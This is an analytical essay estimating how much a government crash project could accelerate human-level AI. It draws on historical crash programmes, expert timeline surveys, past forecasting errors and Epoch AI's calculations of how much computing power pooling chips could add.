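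Bush's December 1942 forecast is the most useful model. He saw an extremely small chance of producing one bomb a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945 and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Engineers from industry had reviewed the plans before he made the forecast. DuPont's managers had been more pessimistic, and thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

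Much of the MAUD Committee's error came from how long governments took to commit themselves. Its schedule allowed about 29 months from mid-1941, assuming that work would go ahead without much delay. President Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until December 28, 1942, and the first bomb exploded just under 31 months later. Research continued while approval was pending, so counting from that date makes the committee's estimate look slightly more accurate than it was. A forecast for an AI Manhattan Project could also underestimate how long a government would take to commit.

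The cost estimates were much less accurate. Reed, a physicist who has studied the project's archives, gives the cost of the June 1942 plan as $85 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the original estimate for 1942 to 1944 as about $148 million. Bush estimated $400 million in December 1942, and the final cost was about $2.2 billion, fifteen times the $148 million estimate. The government stayed close to its December 1942 schedule partly because it was willing to pay whatever was needed. A project with a fixed budget would probably have finished later.

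### When a bomb would have come anyway

Other countries' programmes offer some evidence. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, Japan was short of resources, and Britain lacked the means for a full programme while fighting for survival. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests are a poor measure of how much time the Manhattan Project saved. Soviet spies had obtained American designs, and Soviet leaders knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so without the American project they would probably have taken longer. A rich country at peace, however, might have moved faster than the Soviet Union could after the German invasion. The Soviet programme was also a crash project, so it can't show how long ordinary research would have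 taken.

Bush thought that his plan, if approved, would show by early 1944 whether the materials would explode, and that without it the answer might take "many years." He noted that reactors built for electric power would produce plutonium as a by-product. A peaceful world interested in nuclear power would therefore have come close to a bomb, perhaps in the 1950s. Levin and Maas assume that the work would have taken more than a decade without a crash project, but they don't derive that figure.

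The Manhattan Project plausibly brought the atomic bomb forward by five to fifteen years, though this estimate is little better than a guess. The war that produced the project also stopped much ordinary physics and made Fermi and other refugees fear a German bomb, so nobody can isolate the project's effect on the date.

### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The programme cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Spending peaked in 1966 at 0.4% of US GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project.

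Apollo's engineers understood the physics well from the start. They could calculate a route to the Moon, and work on the huge engines for the Saturn V rocket had begun in the 1950s. They still had to learn how to join two spacecraft in orbit and build a computer small enough to fly with the crew, but they could test each part in turn. A fire killed three astronauts in January 1967 and kept crews on the ground for about 21 months. The programme still met its deadline, partly because uncrewed test flights continued.

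Apollo may have brought its goal forward by more years than any other crash project. Without the race against the Soviet Union, the first Moon landing might have come decades later. Nobody has landed there since December 1972, because no company could make money from it and no government has wanted it badly enough. The Soviet Union also tried to send people to the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four launches.

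### Two state projects for machine intelligence

In 1982, Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could hold conversations, translate between languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. The planners relied heavily on one approach, logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. They set hardware targets in logical inferences per second.

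The government spent about ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million. By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but these could not converse or reason in anything like the way the planners had hoped. Ordinary computers had also become fast enough to remove much of the need for special machines. The ministry gave the software away.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project. Levin and Maas put its spending at about $100 million a year until 1993 and describe its aim as what people would now call AGI, which slightly overstates the plan. DARPA promised three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant that talked with fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. But all three required machines that could see, understand speech or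 plan much better than anyone knew how to make them.

The vehicle could follow roads slowly at a test site near Denver, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. DARPA ended that part of the programme in the late 1980s. The initiative helped advance parallel computing and speech recognition but came nowhere near general machine intelligence.

Both projects were tiny beside the Manhattan Project, but a rough calculation suggests that lack of money was not the main problem. DARPA's $100 million was about 0.002% of US GDP in the mid-1980s. Spending 0.4% of GDP would have multiplied that budget by about 170. Computing power per dollar was then growing roughly tenfold every five or six years, so if all the extra money had gone into computers, researchers in 1985 would have had the computing power that the original budget could buy in about 1997. Neural networks did not clearly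 overtake other methods of recognising images until 2012, when they had faster chips and more than a million labelled photographs to learn from. A much larger programme could have brought some of this forward, but few people in 1985 would have known to spend the money on it.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to deliver 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. It committed about $18 billion that year, or 0.08% of GDP. Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. US deliveries did not pass 300 million doses until around the end of April 2021, so the vaccines were developed on time but manufacturing ran about three months late. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop in the 1960s.

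Much of the basic research was already done. Scientists had worked for decades on vaccines made from messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus. They also knew from earlier work on related coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The first trial volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

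Warp Speed's managers used some of the Manhattan Project's methods. They backed six main vaccine candidates using three kinds of technology, paid for factories before trials had finished, and obtained priority for scarce supplies. They could not remove one serial bottleneck, because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease naturally before they could tell whether a vaccine worked. That took only a few months because the virus was spreading so fast.

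### What separated the successes from the failures

The Congressional Research Service adds another case, the energy research the US government funded after the 1970s oil shocks. By 2008 this research had cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and its results were generally weaker. All six cases are shown together below.

| Project | Peak share of GDP | Main unknown at the start | Result |
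|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | How much material a bomb needed and how to make it | Bomb close to the December 1942 schedule |
| Apollo | 0.4% | How to build and combine the parts | Landing five months early |
| US energy research | 0.1% | Which technologies people would buy | Mixed, with no single deadline |
| Fifth Generation | About 0.002% | How to make machines reason and use language | Hardware built, main aim missed |
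| Strategic Computing | About 0.002% | How to make machines see, listen and plan | Useful parts, main aim missed |
| Operation Warp Speed | 0.08% | Whether the vaccines worked in people | First doses on time, full quantity late |

The clearest difference between these projects is the kind of knowledge that was missing. People on the three successful projects knew what they had to build and could test whether each part worked, while those on the two machine intelligence projects lacked a working theory of intelligence. Money does not explain the pattern, since Warp Speed succeeded with a smaller share of GDP than energy research had at its peak. Backing several methods at once does not explain it either, since Apollo mostly followed a single design after 1962.

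This fits the runway idea, but the fit is partly circular, because it is easy to say that a project was on the runway once it has succeeded. The Fifth Generation planners also had a detailed schedule, separate teams and numerical targets, and someone looking for a runway in 1982 might have thought they had one. They achieved much of what they had planned for hardware but found that more inferences per second didn't produce intelligence. AI developers today are in a much stronger position because their systems already do valuable work. But rising benchmark scores could still mislead them, as the inference targets misled the Japanese, if the benchmarks leave out something that human-level AI needs.

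The Congressional Research Service also emphasises that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, while energy research was supposed to produce technology that was diverse, profitable and clean. It adds that the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to succeed in a market. An AI Manhattan Project would lack such a clear goal, but it might find customers easily, since companies already pay for AI systems well below human level.

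### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Six cases would be too few to reliably estimate how often crash projects succeed, even if they had been picked at random. If a forecaster starts with no opinion about the success rate and counts three successes in six, the 90% range for the true rate still runs from about 23% to 77%.

The best-known crash projects are a biased sample because people remember successes more often than failures. People call a proposal a "Manhattan Project" because the original worked. Few remember that the US government spent fifteen years and about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber that never flew. Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing. If people remember nine in ten successes but only two in ten failures, a true success rate of 18% will look like 50%.

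A success rate also doesn't measure how much time a successful project saved, which depends on who else was trying. Apollo may have saved decades because nobody else had a strong reason to pay for a Moon landing. The Manhattan Project probably saved less time, because the bomb had military value to several governments. Pfizer turned down federal money for developing its vaccine, although it had a US order worth $1.95 billion and its partner BioNTech received help from the German government. Its vaccine was the first that American regulators authorised. Without Warp Speed, the first vaccine would therefore probably have arrived at about the same time, but with fewer doses and fewer alternative vaccines. Human-level AI resembles the vaccine more than the Moon landing in this respect, because several rich companies are already trying to build it.

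## What experts have forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

Past crash projects are only loose comparisons for AI, so AI researchers' views on extra funding are also useful. In March 2009, three researchers asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence, what extra funding would do. Most thought that even $100 billion a year would make little difference.

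### The survey that asked about a crash project

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and surpassing human intelligence. For each, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would happen. They answered once assuming ordinary funding and once assuming $100 billion a year for AGI research. That sum was about 0.7% of US GDP in 2009, well above the Manhattan Project's peak share.

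With ordinary funding, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Assuming an extra $100 billion moved these dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by a research group that collects AI forecasts. But a typing error put the sum at $1 billion on some forms, so the results probably understate the effect the group expected from $100 billion.

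Even allowing for that, the respondents expected the money to make little difference. Suppose AGI research was already receiving $100 million a year, which is a generous estimate, and the extra funding moved the median from 2040 to 2036. A thousandfold increase in funding would then have cut the wait from 31 years to 27, a speedup of 1.15 times. In the research production function, that corresponds to an exponent λ of about 0.02, far below the working range of 0.2 to 0.6.

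*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the respondents' reasons. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. One expected each generation of software tools to grow out of the last, which would take time even in a crash project. Several thought a large increase in funding would slow the field down because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration, and another feared it would make the field less tolerant of dissent. Several opposed a "Manhattan Project" that backed a single approach, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project, and favored modest grants for many groups.

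Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have gained most from extra funding. But AGI research was then a small specialty outside mainstream AI, and a government with $100 billion a year to spend might well have given it to larger laboratories with other ideas instead.

In hindsight, though, the worry about a single approach looks justified. Probability theory had the most support of the specific technical approaches in the survey, and a strong majority favoured designs that combined several methods. Few would have chosen very large neural networks trained to predict text. A crash project in 2009 that funded only the experts' favourite approach would probably have picked the wrong one.

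### The Turing test and the price of computing

GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025 (Jones and Bergen, 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*), fifteen years before the AGI-09 median. This was not wildly outside the forecast, since a straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives about a 20% chance of a pass by 2025. The test may also have been easier than the one respondents had in mind, because the organisers told those who asked to imagine an hour-long version that a chatbot could not pass with tricks.

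Computing power was a large part of what had changed since 2009. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which judges in the same study took for the human 56% of the time, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Roadrunner at Los Alamos, the fastest supercomputer at the time of the AGI-09 conference, could do about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the same training would have taken it roughly 1,100 years. But Roadrunner cost only about $100 million, so a project with $100 billion could, in theory, have bought a thousand of them and finished the training in a little over a year.

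The respondents may therefore have underestimated how much funding could help. They were right that its effect would be limited, because nobody in 2009 knew what program to run on those thousand machines. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, until 2017. A well-funded project might have found something similar sooner by running more experiments, but nobody knows how much sooner.

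Computing power alone was not enough to pass the test either. GPT-4o, when it had no instruction to play a human character, fooled judges 21% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

### What researchers think progress depends on

AI Impacts later asked a related question about the past. It asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine that the field had received less of some resource over the previous decade. The table gives the median answers from its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

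| Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much research effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Computing costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |

These answers imply rough values for the exponent λ. If half the researchers would have made 75% as much progress, λ is about 0.4, because 0.5^0.4 is roughly 0.75. The two surveys give values of 0.4 to 0.5 for researchers and 0.6 to 0.7 for funding. The true values would be somewhat higher if ideas get harder to find, because a slower field would have had more easy ideas left. With an exponent of 0.6 to 0.7, ten times the funding would make research four to five times as fast.

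That is a much larger effect than the AGI-09 group expected. The AI Impacts respondents are probably the better guides to today's methods, because they came from mainstream machine learning and had watched neural networks improve as chips became cheaper. But only 59 to 71 people answered each of these questions in 2016, and halving a past budget is a much smaller change than multiplying a future one by ten.

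The hardware answers are the most relevant to a crash project. The median respondent in 2022 thought the field would have made 60% less progress if the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, even though a 5-fold fall is slightly more than half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. A government can't easily make chips cheaper, but it can buy more of them.

### Current dates

The most carefully defined recent estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and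 costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

The panellists first estimated the chance that most of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen, and the medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so they are not ordinary medians.

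The experts' figure converts to an ordinary median of about 2057. The ordinary median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave 75% by 2065, and a straight line between 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% at about 2057. This is approximate because the medians of separate answers need not fit together exactly.

Later in 2026, several prominent people gave much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, so his date has hardly moved in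 fifteen years.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics changed his mind, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Stockfish study, remains more cautious. In a debate Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

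In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
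| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | August 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | Spring 2026 | The institute's AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
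| Experts on the panel | Spring 2026 | The institute's AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

The early dates are not independent. Hassabis and Legg work for the same company, which gains from public confidence in AI, and all these forecasters have been reacting to the same few months of news. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up research. If the forecasters have misjudged that speed-up, they will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

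### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Changing the definition can shift a forecast by decades, even when the same people answer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when AI could do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answers were 10 years for half the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%, so going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%. The institute's definition of AGI requires only 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, while the AI Impacts milestones allow no exceptions.

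Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked half their respondents in 2023 to name the year by which AI had a 50% chance of doing every task. They asked the others how likely AI was to do so by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of doing every task within twenty years, but those who had first considered particular jobs gave it a 0.01% chance of doing every job.

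AGI has already arrived if it is defined loosely enough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

But different definitions can't explain the whole spread. Patel expects his milestone about twenty years sooner than the institute's panel expects its own, even though his is in one way harder, since it requires AI to match the best expert in each field rather than beat nine professionals in ten. The institute's limit on cost, and its requirement that most panellists agree, might account for a few of those years. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement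 about how fast AI will improve.

Forecasters also attach different conditions to their dates. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major negative disruption to science. Neither condition excludes a crash project, so the dates may already allow for the possibility of one. Subtracting the time a crash project would save may therefore count some of that time twice.

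### Errors in both directions

AI researchers have a reputation for promising too much too soon. The early record partly supports that reputation, but several recent forecasts gave dates that were far too late.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | By about 2000, machines would fool judges 30% of the time in five minutes | Machines did this reliably only in the 2020s |
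| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer would be world chess champion by 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines could do any human work by 1985 | They still can't in late 2026 |
| 1972 | Most people in Donald Michie's poll | Human-level AI would take at least 50 years | Correct so far |
| 2009 | AGI-09 median | AI would pass a Turing test by 2040 | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
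| 2024 | AI Impacts median | AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | AI solved one in September 2026 |

Simon was an expert when he made his mistaken forecasts. He was a founder of the field and later won a Nobel prize in economics. He and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and they expected programs to do other kinds of thinking soon. Michie, a British AI pioneer, got more cautious answers when he polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Writers who quote Simon as typical of his time tend to leave out that poll, perhaps because people remember bold forecasts that failed better than cautious ones that held up.

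Published predictions have often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts' dates have looked much like those of amateurs. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem worthwhile, but far enough away that nobody will soon prove the forecaster wrong. AI researchers also get little practice at forecasting, because a prediction about human-level AI can take decades to check, while a weather forecaster learns the result the next day.

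The median forecasts in expert surveys have moved a good deal. AI Impacts reports that in surveys before 2016, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was between 2035 and 2050. In 2016 it was 2061 for AI that could do every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report that when some of the same people were surveyed again in 2019, their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The median was 2060 in a new sample in 2022 and 2047 in the 2023 sample.

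The thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys happened within about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in who answered is unlikely to explain it, because although Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. The survey's median date for automating every occupation moved further, from 2164 to 2116. A single year's news therefore shifted the survey date by more than the AGI-09 respondents thought $100 billion a year would.

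The most dramatic recent miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The median answer was in thirty years, but OpenAI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, 21 months later. Researchers had also misjudged the order of events, expecting in 2023 that AI would write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems.

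The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better, but not well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

### How recent forecasts scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in 6 months tended to arrive in 6 to 18 months.

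Todd's own forecasts show how the errors arose. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd has argued for years that AGI may come soon and he chose which forecasts to score, but these numbers are easy to check.

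Forecasts made only a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, so people who expected it early did not exaggerate AI's progress over the next year.

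None of this shows that early dates for human-level AI are right. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored concern benchmarks and revenue, and AI could exceed all of them and still be unable to do some part of a manager's or a scientist's job. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes future events almost month by month. In the summer of 2026, the project compared the scenario with actual events and judged that they were unfolding at about 70% to 90% of the forecast pace. At 75%, events that the scenario placed a year apart would come sixteen months apart.

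This made *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined, although it was too fast overall and too slow in places. For example, it had the largest AI company earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd also points out that the scenario describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. They would therefore have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

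By November the project was worried that its scenario was too slow. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already accelerating research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This comparison covers only one part of the scenario, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, it led the forecasters to move their dates. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

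One of the scenario's clearest misses was its forecast of a crash project in China, in which the government would bring the country's leading AI developers together in mid-2026 and concentrate the country's new chips in one enormous data centre. By early December there was no public sign of this. The scenario's forecasts about the technology were more accurate.

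## How much computing power a project could add

*AI 2027* expected China to bring together its leading AI developers and their chips. The best-known estimate of what an American crash project could achieve depends mostly on the same step. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that such a project could manage a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, also called its training compute. A run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the one behind xAI's Grok 3, the largest known when they wrote, and 10,000 times as large as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-4. They thought it would put the growth of training compute about two years ahead of trend.

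### Epoch AI's calculation

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, assumed that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' computing power and spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They also assumed ample political support, so that only physical limits mattered. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would now be about $122 billion a year. For Apollo they used 0.8%, or $244 billion a year. That share was NASA's whole budget at its peak, roughly twice what went to the Moon programme.

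Their first method starts with the project's budget. The table shows the calculation for the larger budget, using the price and speed of the H100, an NVIDIA chip that has become the standard unit for AI computing power.

| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion |
| Part left for hardware | 80% | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much every year | Multiply by 3.99 | Worth $779 billion at first-year prices |
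| Computing power per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves | 40% | 5.9 × 10²⁸ operations |
| Less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast | Multiply by 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸.

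Berg and Ho's second method starts with the supply of chips. The United States already had about $99 billion of AI hardware, and if NVIDIA's revenue stayed on trend, American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the total would be the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they thought could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the results of the two methods. With the table's assumptions about speed and precision, 27 million H100s would do 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, almost exactly the headline figure.

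The two methods agree because the yearly sums are so close. The project would buy roughly the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway, and it would get ahead by using all of them to train one model. A frontier training run normally uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. So the estimated gain comes mostly from concentrating chips on one training run, and depends much less on money than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

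The project's two-year lead depends on the assumed growth rate. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, after a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in about August 2029, twenty months after the project. If it grew fivefold a year, the rate since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it would get there at the end of 2028, one year after the project.

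### Why the head start does not compound

Berg and Ho also estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as before and bring scaling forward by about a year.

A simple rule connects those two numbers. Suppose the leading company has computing power C₀ today and multiplies it by g every year. It will reach a target C₁ after

t = ln(C₁ / C₀) / ln g

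years. A project that multiplies today's computing power by J, and then grows at the same rate, will take

t = ln(C₁ / (J × C₀)) / ln g

years. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

Years saved = ln J / ln g

With J at 4.5 and g at 4, the project saves 1.1 years. The saving does not depend on the target C₁, so it is the same whether human-level AI needs ten times today's computing power or a thousand times. A project with 4.5 times the company's computing power in 2027 will still have 4.5 times as much in 2030, and the company will still be 1.1 years behind.

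The project's lead would widen only if it raised g, the rate at which computing power grows. If computing power grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold, a hundredfold increase would come five and a half months sooner, and a ten-thousandfold increase eleven months sooner. Merging companies would not raise g, because it only pools chips that already exist.

More recent data suggest a slightly smaller J. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had. The estimate for DeepMind is especially uncertain. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, near the top of its range, it was the leader and J was only 2.8.

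A reasonable current value for g is 4, since OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A lower value may soon be more realistic, because no company can outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| What the project pools | J | Years saved at g = 5 | At g = 4 | At g = 2.5 |
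|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The five leading developers | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Berg and Ho's consolidated project | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| The five leading developers, with no customers to serve | 7.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The last row reflects that only about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2025. The rest ran its products for around a billion users. A project that put all five developers' chips into research would have seven times what OpenAI had for that purpose. It would also shut down services that many people and businesses depend on, and lose the revenue that pays for new chips. Companies rarely face such a stark choice, but a government in an emergency might.

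Even the fixed head start is probably too generous. OpenAI's computing power has been growing fourfold a year partly because the company has been taking a larger share of the world's chips, and a project that already held all five developers' chips would have much less left to take. Suppose the project's computing power grew only as fast as the world's, which rose 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If human-level AI needed 16 times the leader's current computing power, a company growing fourfold a year would get there in two years. The project would start with 3.5 times as much as the leader and take about 1.6 years, saving five months instead of eleven. The company would match the project's computing power in a little under three years.

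### Chips, prices and war

Berg and Ho assumed that the project could get the chips it needed, but by 2026 this had become the hardest part. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the shortage to the factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In late 2025 its chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from NVIDIA and Broadcom for more capacity. Memory is also short, because the type that AI chips need takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

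A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Until then, a government with a large budget would mainly be bidding against American companies for the same chips. Competition for limited supply has already raised prices. Renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, although newer chips are much better, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the output, and CNAS concludes that extra capacity is in some cases unavailable at any price.

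A government, unlike a rich company, can give its orders the "DX" priority rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI. The rating would let the project get NVIDIA's chips ahead of other buyers, but it would not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more of them. The government might also claim factory time that now goes to phones, which have historically used far more advanced chip capacity than AI has. But AI companies have been outbidding phone makers for years, so less of that factory time is left to claim.

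A war over Taiwan would be the worst case for chip supply, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that it is also one of the more likely reasons for a national project. For a company that would otherwise quadruple its computing power, a year without new chips would cause a delay slightly longer than the time saved by merging the five developers. Even with the project, human-level AI would therefore arrive later than it would in peacetime without one. But compared with having no project during the same war, the merger would save more time than usual, because companies cut off from new chips would need many years to match the combined total on their own.

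The large jump in scale is another difficulty. Developers normally train a series of intermediate models to find problems before committing to a very large run. Berg and Ho suggest that such trial runs are part of the reason GPT-4.5 took more time and people than expected. A 500-fold increase would compress about four years of ordinary scaling into less than three, and pooling chips can't remove the delay from trial runs that have to be done one after another.

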